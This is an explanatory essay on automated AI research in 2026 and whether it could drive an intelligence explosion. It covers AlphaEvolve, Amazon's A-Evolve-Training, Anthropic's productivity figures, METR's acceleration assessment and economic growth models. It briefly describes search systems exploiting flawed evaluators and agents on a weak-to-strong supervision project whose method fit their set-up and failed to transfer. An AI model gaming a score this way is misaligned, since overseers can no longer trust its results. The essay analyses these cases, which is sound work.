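Most claims in 2026 that recursive self-improvement had begun referred to automated AI research, which takes two forms. Either people lead the research and use AI to work faster, or an AI system runs a project by itself, from designing the experiments to reporting the result. Companies rely mainly on the first form, so it has more effect on how fast AI is advancing now. The second is closer to what Good had in mind, and it is easier to study because a single project has a beginning, an end and usually a score.

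### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, searches for better programs. The user gives it a description of the problem, a simple initial program and an evaluator that scores programs. AlphaEvolve keeps a population of candidate programs. In each round, a language model changes some of the better ones and the evaluator scores the results. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this process to natural selection. The Darwin Gödel Machine works in much the same way, but it evolves versions of itself rather than solutions to problems its users choose.

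Some of those problems come from AI development. A survey of scientific agents, *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), lists data-centre scheduling, matrix multiplication and circuit design among AlphaEvolve's uses. Scheduling means deciding which machine runs which job. A poor decision can leave a machine with free memory but no free processors, so the memory goes to waste. When Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025, it reported that one of the system's scheduling rules was recovering 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. AlphaEvolve also sped up a routine used to train Gemini, Google's family of language models, by 23%, which shortened training time by 1%.

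AlphaEvolve, which uses Gemini models to rewrite code, sped up the training of its own future components. This is a real feedback loop, but a 1% reduction in training time shortens a 100-day run by one day.

Both tasks suit AlphaEvolve because solutions are easy to score. A simulator can replay old jobs under a new scheduling rule, and a timer can measure a routine. For other tasks, writing the evaluator may be the hard part. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve in mathematics, experts spent many months finding the hidden constraints that would steer it towards valid solutions. In scheduling, for example, an evaluator that rewarded full machines but ignored the need for spares would favour a rule that kept none in case machines failed.

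### Four rounds of post-training

Post-training is the later stage of training, when developers take a model that has already learned from a vast amount of text and train it further on selected tasks. A-Evolve-Training, the Amazon system that nearly matched the best human entry on a public leaderboard, automates this stage. Each round has four steps (Shi, He and colleagues, *A-Evolve-Training*, 2026).

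1. *Copy.* The system makes eight copies of a workspace that people built and checked. It holds the starting model, the data pipeline, and the code for training and testing.
2. *Experiment.* Eight identical coding agents take one copy each. One repeats the standard recipe, to show how much scores vary by chance. The other seven try different kinds of change, such as a new mixture of data or a new training schedule, and fix whatever breaks.
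3. *Collect.* Another agent reads all the results, looks up the leaderboard and writes a report under fixed headings.
4. *Redirect.* A "meta agent" uses the report to rewrite the instructions for the next round, including a growing list of dead ends. It follows rules that it can read but can't change.

The task was an NVIDIA challenge made up of logic puzzles in which the solver must work out a hidden rule. Progress over the four rounds looked like this.

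| Round | Main approach | Internal score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A recipe written by people | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | Adjusting basic training settings | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | Combining improvements and measuring noise | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | Working on the weakest type of puzzle | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | Favouring changes that carry over to the leaderboard | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The best human entry scored 0.87, and the system ranked eighth out of about 4,000. In the third round, the agents raised the internal score on equation puzzles from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82, but the leaderboard score barely moved. They then gave those puzzles less weight, and the internal score on them fell but the leaderboard score did not. Because of these two results, the meta agent stopped relying on the internal score.

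Shi and colleagues regard this as a discovery, because the system changed what it counted as evidence. But people had supplied part of it by writing rules for the meta agent that ranked the leaderboard above the internal score and treated a gap between the two as informative. The system found where the gap was and worked out what to do about it. The score also calls for caution, because the leaderboard guided the search as well as measuring the outcome, the last two gains were only 0.01 each, and the campaign ran once.

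An earlier design copied the structure of a human research team, with data, training and evaluation specialists handing work to one another. It failed because small unnoticed changes accumulated along with the intended ones until nobody could tell which change had caused a result. In the version that worked, the agents keep no memory of earlier rounds and every round starts from the original workspace, so only the written instructions carry over. The system accumulates knowledge about what to try, but the improved model from one round is not used in the next.

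A scale of 30 billion weights is unusual, since most public demonstrations have used models of about 124 million. In one of those demonstrations, each experiment lasts five minutes, so an agent can repeat anything that looks doubtful, whereas every repeat at 30 billion weights is a full training run. Amazon has also run the loop on models of 120 billion and 550 billion weights, but Shi and colleagues had no human results to compare those with, and claim only that the loop ran to completion.

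### Agents on a supervision problem

In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which agents worked on an open question in AI safety: can a weaker model reliably supervise a stronger one? The question matters because people may eventually have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. In the experiment, the lower reference point is the performance of the weak supervisor, and the upper one is that of the strong model after training on correct answers. A method scores by how much of the gap it closes:

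share recovered = (result − lower point) / (upper point − lower point).

Anthropic reports that AI agents recovered 97% of the gap between a weak model's score and the score a strong model could reach. If the weak model scored 60% and the strong one could reach 80%, a method that brought the strong model to 70% would recover half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours, and the computing cost about $18,000. They proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with other agents working in parallel.

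The comparison favours the agents, since two people working for a week put in perhaps 80 hours between them, a tenth of the agents' total. But companies would also use agents this way in practice, running hundreds of hours of work in parallel, at $22.50 an hour in this case. The more serious weakness is that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, the ones that matter for supervision. The agents scored very well on the set-up they were given, but part of their method seems to have been specific to it.

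Chen and colleagues report that agents which write up their own findings produce fluent papers whose claims are hard to audit. By contrast, outsiders can at least check a leaderboard score or a recovered share.

### Anthropic's figures on its own work

Anthropic's essay from June 2026 gives the most detailed public account of how a company uses AI in research that people lead. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. (The essay's introduction compares against 2021–2025 instead, which is a looser baseline because output had already begun to rise in 2025.)

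Anthropic also tests each new model on a fixed task, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. These figures measure the speed of the finished program, not how quickly Claude does research. They also depend on how inefficient the original code was, so code that engineers had already tuned for years would speed up less.

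Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks, as judged by another copy of Claude, reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such task, an upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging option responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. An engineer would normally have needed two or three days. Some of Claude's work might never have been done otherwise. In April, it made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The supervising engineer thought this would have taken a person four years.

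It is harder to establish how much faster this makes people. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked exactly what the question was and how long people spent answering it. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, had similar doubts about an earlier staff survey when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. It found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers (METR, 2026). Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no".

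METR had reason to distrust self-reports. In its 2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them 20% faster. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, newer models appear to speed programmers up, but the trial had become unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, which a fair comparison required.

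### Why eight times the code is not eight times the progress

Suppose that a project takes one unit of time, and that a share *p* of it goes on work that AI makes *s* times as fast. The rest of the work, 1 − *p*, takes as long as before, while the accelerated part now takes *p*/*s*. Dividing the old time by the new gives the speed-up of the whole project:

S = 1 / [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*].

This is Amdahl's law. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the argument in 1967 about machines with many processors, which can divide some parts of a calculation among themselves but not others. S cannot exceed 1/(1 − *p*), however large *s* becomes.

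| Share of the project spent on coding | Speed-up if coding is 8 times as fast | Speed-up if coding takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.28 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 1.78 | 2 |
| 75% | 2.91 | 4 |
| 90% | 4.71 | 10 |

AlphaEvolve's work on Gemini illustrates Amdahl's law. AlphaEvolve made one routine 23% faster, but this shortened training by only 1%, so the routine must have taken up about 5% of the training time. Even if the routine had run instantly, training would have been only about 5% shorter.

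Besides writing code, the work of Anthropic's engineers includes deciding what to build, reviewing code and waiting for training runs. If these tasks took up half of a project, coding eight times as fast would speed up the whole project by a factor of 1.78. AI can speed up these tasks too, and Claude now reviews proposed code changes, but it can't make an experiment on a fixed number of chips finish much sooner unless it finds more efficient code.

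Amdahl's law applies here to how fast engineers write code, but Anthropic measured how much code they merge. If engineers had done the same kinds of projects in less time, their merged code and finished projects would have grown by the same factor. For both to grow eightfold, coding would have had to take up at least 87.5% of their time, even if AI had made it instantaneous. So either AI has also sped up much of the other work, or engineers now write more code for each result. For example, an engineer who still spends half the day coding, at eight times the old speed, will merge eight times as much code but get no more of the other work done.

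Thomas Kwa of METR used this kind of reasoning on LessWrong to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers had become. He notes that some of his colleagues disagree. In a comment there, a reader describes a team that can now test more product ideas in code, at lower cost, but finds good ones about as often as before. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

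### METR's measurement

A direct measure of progress has to look at the models the research produces rather than the code that goes into it, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* does. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees. It took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

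Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what this covered: metrics on different stages of training, the computing used in each, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. But Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

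METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. It dated each model by when most Anthropic employees could use it, so that models the company never released could go on the same timeline as public ones. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on what METR assumed about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4.

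Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for that lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. If the earlier scores were too low, the acceleration would look larger than it was. Suppose the index had appeared to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19. If the true earlier rate was 13, the pace has increased about 1.5 times, not 1.9. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump when Mythos arrived, with no lasting change in pace. Newer internal scores from unreleased models make that reading less plausible.

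METR also based its figure on evidence other than the index. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by Scripps News, described the company as developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year before. That description leaves out the restriction to well-specified tasks, on which models improve most easily because a program can score the result. It is unknown how much of the gain extends to open-ended work.

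METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It judged that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and Anthropic had likewise credited the jump that came with Mythos to human research. METR thought that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If AI accounted for exactly 80% of a rise from 1 to 1.9, it alone would have brought the pace to about 1.7. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas, while another thought hiring was the biggest factor.

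New training methods can produce a similar pattern even if AI systems do none of the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an earlier speed-up on three of four measures, including the original index. The speed-up seemed to come from reasoning models, whose scores rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. A break in the trend is therefore weak evidence about its cause. METR bases its case for crediting AI on other information, which is not public.

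Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material included METR's reasons for attributing most of the present acceleration to AI, according to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). METR could state its conclusions and say where a redaction mattered, but it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check, and said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

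The result still deserves weight. Mowshowitz writes that METR had no financial stake in a high number and that its staff had not expected much acceleration before the investigation. Estimates in Anthropic's documents had also risen over the preceding weeks, from at least 1.5 to about 1.7, and METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in Anthropic's private risk report implied a speed-up of 1.97. These estimates share much of the same data, so they support one another less than independent measurements would, but some speed-up is hard to deny. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, lists the same limitations and still considers the central finding significant. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section*, from the same day, METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July.

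Measuring AI capabilities is becoming both harder and more important. Mythos Preview could work on tasks that take people at least 16 hours, which was near the limit of what METR could measure without writing new tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR study of public models from later in November, describes the same difficulty.

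### How much faster the researchers would have to be

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimated how much faster in three steps.

Models improve because companies use more computing power to train them and because better algorithms get more out of the same computing power. Suppose each supplied half of the old pace of improvement. If computing power keeps growing as before, doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve three times as fast, since ½ + ½ × 3 = 2. Because the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it are uncertain, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

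Finding better algorithms requires researchers' labour and also computing for experiments. She assumes that the two matter equally, in a formula common in economics:

rate of improvement ∝ √(labour × computing for experiments).

With the same computing power, doubling the rate of progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Researchers also find the easiest ideas first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more labour as time passes. Cotra estimates about 10 times the labour. She pictures this as each researcher having ten days for every day that passes in the outside world, rather than as ten extra colleagues, because they would get in one another's way.

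In October, Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Cotra finds the match with her calculation surprisingly good. It may be partly luck, because people voted in the polls with emoji and METR treated the results as very loose evidence, and because her calculation amplifies any error in the pace it starts from. On the same assumptions, and before the third step, METR's lowest and highest figures of 1.3 and 3 would imply that researchers work about 2.6 and 25 times as fast, respectively.

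The estimated speed-up also depends on the formula. Cotra's sets no upper limit because it lets extra thought partly replace computing. For example, a researcher with more time can design a smaller experiment that answers the same question. Under Amdahl's law, if waiting for experiments takes up half the time and nothing can shorten it, the search for better algorithms can at most double in speed. Real research probably lies between the two, and where it lies affects whether faster research can keep speeding itself up.

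OpenAI's public statements describe milestones more than measurements. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026 and a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company unveiled the intern on schedule, though it still needs human direction. This suggests that Anthropic isn't the only company relying on AI for research, but it doesn't show how much faster OpenAI's models are improving.

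### Choosing what to study

Anthropic says people are still better than models at research taste, which means choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. To see whether this is changing, it collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A copy of Claude that was given the session's outcome then compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's. It rated the suggestion from Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, as better 51% of the time. In April 2026, it rated Mythos Preview's as better 64% of the time.

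The trend is informative, but the level is weak evidence of whether people or models have better judgement, because the person had chosen badly in every case. Models did worse than people on *Sci∏vot*, but that test has the opposite bias, because its cases came from occasions when a senior scientist had overruled an AI agent. Neither test compares people and models on day-to-day decisions.

Anthropic also argues that taste may matter less than people suppose, because major new ideas in AI arrive years apart and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This argument is stronger when experiments are quick and cheap. Suppose a good researcher's ideas work a quarter of the time and an AI system's work a tenth of the time. By testing four ideas, the researcher has a 68% chance that at least one works (1 − 0.75⁴). The AI system needs ten tests for a 65% chance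 (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The six extra tests hardly matter if each takes minutes, but if each is a training run of several weeks, as in A-Evolve-Training, they cost more than employing the researcher.

This works only if something can recognise a success. Chen and colleagues divide the choice of research direction into two problems. One is checking whether an idea worked, which gets easier as evaluators improve. The other is deciding what deserves evaluation, and no evaluator helps with that, because each one applies a standard that has already been chosen. In the supervision project, the agents designed every experiment, but people had decided that the question was worth asking and that the recovered share of the gap was the right way to score it. The agents raised that share to 97%, but this result did not show whether their method would work on a production-scale model. Someone had to think of checking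 that separately.

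## Whether each improvement speeds up the next

METR estimates that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast, which is a single change of pace. In an intelligence explosion, the improvements themselves would keep raising the pace. That depends on the second, third and fourth of the seven assumptions: gains extend to the ability to make further improvements, returns do not shrink quickly, and software alone is enough. Economists examine all three with a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995.

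### The growth model

Let S be the level of AI software, meaning how much useful work AI programs get out of a fixed stock of chips, and let L be the amount of research labour. Then

growth rate of S ∝ L^λ · S^(−β).

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the speed of progress. In practice, researchers duplicate some of one another's work, so λ is below 1. At λ = 0.6, doubling their number speeds up progress by only 52%. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, which developers can do only once. The next gain takes more work. At β = 0.4, each doubling of S slows the same researchers down by 24%.

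As long as people do the research, L does not depend on S, and progress slows unless companies keep hiring. If AI systems do it, the same chips can run twice as many of them each time S doubles. L then rises in proportion to S, so the growth rate is proportional to S^(λ−β). With the values above, λ − β is 0.2, so each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or 1.15, and the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last. With the two exponents swapped, λ − β is −0.2, and each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last.

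| λ − β | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10.4 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 0 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| −0.2 | 13.8 months | 41.8 months | 20.2 years |

The sign determines the outcome because the same effect repeats at every doubling. In the top row, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 7.7 years. No real system would get that far. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend such a curve into an S shape, though nobody knows at what point. In the bottom row, progress keeps slowing even though AI does all the research and each generation builds the next, so recursion alone doesn't produce an explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) mentions an older loop of this kind, in which better computer chips run better tools for designing chips.

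Even with a negative sign, software could improve quickly, because the number of researchers could jump when AI takes over the research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025), argues that companies could soon afterwards run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. If L rises a thousandfold at once and λ = 0.4, the pace rises about 16-fold, and the ten doublings in the bottom row take 15 months instead of 20 years. Software still becomes a thousand times better, although progress slows throughout those 15 months.

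### What history suggests about returns

Researchers usually combine the two exponents into a single ratio, *r* = λ/β, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. An *r* above 1 corresponds to a positive λ − β. By Tadepalli's figures, AI software has become about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while the staff of leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, and their ratio gives an estimated *r* of 1.07.

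Eth and Davidson made the same kind of comparison across several areas of computing and concluded that software probably improves faster than research effort grows. Davidson and Houlden followed in 2025 with a simulation that needed a value for the ratio of these two rates, described in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho had estimated that ratio for computer chess in 2024, and Ho and Whitfill returned to the question in 2025 in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Tadepalli compares the results.

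| Source | Area | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of computing | None | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

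Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges extend well below it. Whether *r* is above or below 1 can also depend on what counts as research effort. A company's headcount leaves out the academic ideas it borrows and the chips it uses to run experiments. If all research inputs together tripled each year, the same 2.5-fold gain in efficiency would give an *r* of 0.84, and the loop would slow down.

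Ho and Whitfill, whose estimate for language models is the most favourable in the table, think the debate rests on shakier data than most people realise, and want experiments instead. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a company would give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing and measure how much progress each made. Using AI labour in place of people would make this cheaper. Asking managers how much more they would get done with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both would be cheaper still.

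### Chips for experiments

The model so far assumes that a fixed stock of chips limits only how many AI researchers can run. But these AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If careful thought can replace experiments, fixed hardware slows the loop without stopping it. But if every idea needs a large experiment, a million extra researchers will spend most of their time waiting for chips.

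Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, a plentiful input can make up for a scarce one, but if it is below 1, the scarce input eventually limits the rate of progress. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as computing became cheaper relative to salaries. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024.

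Their two estimates support opposite conclusions. When they measured computing in raw operations, σ was 2.58, so labour can readily replace computing. When they counted how many experiments near the size of the best current model a company could afford, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The results differ because raw computing became much cheaper relative to salaries, while the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than salaries did.

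The second measure seems closer to how AI research works, but the data behind it are worse. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they set it at a third of training computing for every company and year. This assumption fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments in advance, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed. The ratio is also in doubt because Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

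If σ is below 1, Whitfill and Wu show that a software intelligence explosion would require ideas to get *easier* to find as software improves. Even a fixed number of human researchers could then set one off, which they consider fairly implausible. But the pace could still rise a long way before levelling off. When labour and computing have equal weight, unlimited labour can multiply the pace by at most 2^(σ/(1−σ)). At σ = 0.83 the limit is about 30, in line with Tom Davidson's post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* At σ = 0.61, which Tadepalli uses for a related purpose, the limit is about 3. At σ = 1, as in Cotra's calculation, there is no limit.

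Davidson was answering an objection from the research group Epoch AI, for which Erdil and Matthew Barnett wrote about a "software-only singularity" in 2025. According to the objection, if thought and experiments are complements, software progress can accelerate only until computing runs short, and nobody has a good estimate of how complementary they are. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have always also reduced the computing needed for experiments and training runs, so a fixed stock of chips would run more of them. This effect is more limited in Whitfill and Wu's second model. If better algorithms make a small experiment and the frontier model equally efficient, the number of frontier-sized experiments stays the same. The reply works only if researchers can learn what they need from models well below the frontier.

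Some improvements may also need larger training runs before they help. In an extreme example from Cunningham and colleagues, A is the quality of the algorithms, T is the computing power used for training, and capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T. If T is fixed at 10, improving A from 5 to 10 raises capability from 50 to 100, but improving it further has no effect until T rises. Evidence on past algorithms shows larger gains at large scale. That may be because developers expect more chips every year and so look for algorithms that benefit from them. If the supply stopped growing, they might find algorithms that don't need more chips.

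Software improvements could also contribute to an explosion even if they can't sustain one alone. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), by Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, models several kinds of research that speed one another up. Suppose that a 1% improvement in software raises the output of software research by 0.7% and of chip research by 0.4%, while a 1% improvement in chips raises the output of chip research by 0.7% and of software research by 0.4%. Neither field can sustain an acceleration alone, because 0.7 is less than 1. But when both improve by 1%, the output of each rises by 1.1%, and growth accelerates. As Cunningham and colleagues explain, the full model adds an economic loop in which AI raises economic output, which helps pay for more chips. An explosion of this kind doesn't rely on the fourth assumption, and it has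 to wait for factories, power stations and investors, which would give people more time to notice it.

### Work that AI cannot yet do

Amdahl's law describes the limit on how much automating part of a project can speed up the whole. Charles Jones makes a related point about economies in a 2026 paper that Cunningham quotes. Jones argues that automation raises growth, but that "weak links", the necessary tasks that machines still cannot do, hold it back. Growth accelerates only once the vast majority of these tasks have been automated. This matters for the second assumption because better AI software will barely increase the ability to improve AI if the few tasks that only people can do hold up research.

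Tadepalli adds the weak links to the growth model. In the basic version, enough mediocre researchers can always replace a brilliant one, so some number of first-year students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency* is how much work it gets from each chip on those tasks. A software intelligence explosion needs both to improve fast enough, because people remain the bottleneck on tasks AI can't do, and the same chips are spread over more tasks as capability grows.

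Tadepalli estimates capability with METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. This horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Given how METR's test tasks vary in length, each doubling would let AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people, leaving 40% after one doubling, 16% after two and 6% after three. After removing the part of the trend that came from using more computing power in training, Tadepalli estimates the return on capability at 3.45, well above the 1 it needs to reach. Efficiency, with a return of 1.07 in the table, is the likelier obstacle.

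In 200,000 simulations that varied the inputs within plausible ranges, both returns were above 1 in 49% of cases. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. The model also favours an explosion more than it may seem to, because it leaves out the computing needed for experiments and training, and treats length as the only thing that makes a task hard. Choosing what to study may take an expert only a few minutes and still be the last thing AI learns to do well. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty, more than all the other inputs together. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

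### The strength of the loop today

Tadepalli calculates where present trends would lead once AI did nearly all the research, while Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop can already sustain itself. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index and multiply three numbers: the return to research, the growth in research effort from one more index point, and the growth in capability from better algorithms. The first is about 1 and the third about 6.5, so the product exceeds 1 if each extra point raises research effort by about 15%.

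Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 alongside Anthropic's coding agent. In spring 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. Even if that estimate is right and AI gave them no benefit when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, their productivity rose only about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). To reach the threshold, those 16 points would have had to multiply research effort by about nine.

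Based on these figures, the loop could not sustain itself over that period. But the 9% is an average, and the latest points are probably worth more than the first. The staff's informal October estimate of 12 times also supports this. It came with a stronger model and measures speed at people's own tasks, which are only one input to research. However, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing spent on running coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are growing that quickly, the return on each unit may be lower than the calculation assumes.

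The writer Ramez Naam is more pessimistic. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he argues that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, and links to Cunningham and colleagues' model in support. But the figures given with that model, 15% needed and 9% observed, imply a shortfall of less than a factor of two. With so few measurements, the result depends more on the choice of inputs than on the model.

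Extra research labour raises the pace whether λ − β is positive or negative, so METR's finding of a doubled pace also leaves open whether each improvement speeds up the next. The rise could also be temporary. In one of Cunningham and colleagues' examples, the code that runs a model already uses its chips at half their maximum efficiency, so AI can double that efficiency very quickly but then never improve it again.

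### What a closed loop cannot learn

In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), Hector Zenil raises a different objection, based on information theory, that applies to systems that learn only from themselves. The data-processing inequality states that processing data cannot add information about where the data came from. A pollster who has interviewed 1,000 voters can use their answers to simulate a million more, but the simulated voters do not reduce the margin of error. Similarly, a model that trains on its own text learns nothing new about the world from it. The mathematician Leonid Levin proved a similar limit for information measured by the length of the shortest program that produces something. Zenil adds that a preference for simpler explanations does not overcome either limit.

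These theorems support the finding that closed training loops degrade through model collapse, but they restrict information, not ability. A proof contains only what was already implicit in the axioms, yet people may need a century to find it. Patel (2026) notes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that an AI system solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of mathematics' most famous open questions, in 88 hours. AlphaZero likewise became superhuman at chess using only the rules and its own games.

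A loop that runs experiments is also not closed in this sense, because the results bring in new information. Zenil's remedy is "symbolic model synthesis", in which a system builds and tests explicit structures such as programs, equations and causal models. He allows that a neural network that really does this would qualify, and AlphaEvolve's search over programs already comes close. The theorems exclude discovering by reasoning alone a fact that the available data do not determine, such as whether a training method will work on a model far larger than any yet built. Finding that out requires training the model, which again depends on the supply of chips.

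### Forecasts

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in November 2026 that he now expected AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. Earlier that year, he would have said it would take most of a decade. He changed his mind mostly because of mathematics, where AI now solves well-defined problems even though it can't ask deep new questions. He thinks the ability to solve such problems is even more useful in AI research, because companies care more about whether a change measurably improves training than about theory for its own sake.

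Critics replied that somebody still has to define "better". *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) suggests several measures, including how well a model predicts text it has not seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. It adds that methods developed for one task often work for others. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was invented for translation. This is a reasonable defence of the second assumption, but the fourth is still open to objection, because testing a new way of learning video games means training a model first, whereas a program can check a proof without training anything.

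Patel says that better data has contributed more to the first stage of training since 2019 than better architectures have, mainly through filtering and synthetic text, which are jobs for the kind of researcher that AI is replacing. Cunningham and colleagues are less optimistic about the same history, because filtering looks like a gain that developers can make only once. They also distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the wider economy. They think the narrow kind is more likely to accelerate in the near term, but Patel's forecast depends on both kinds accelerating.

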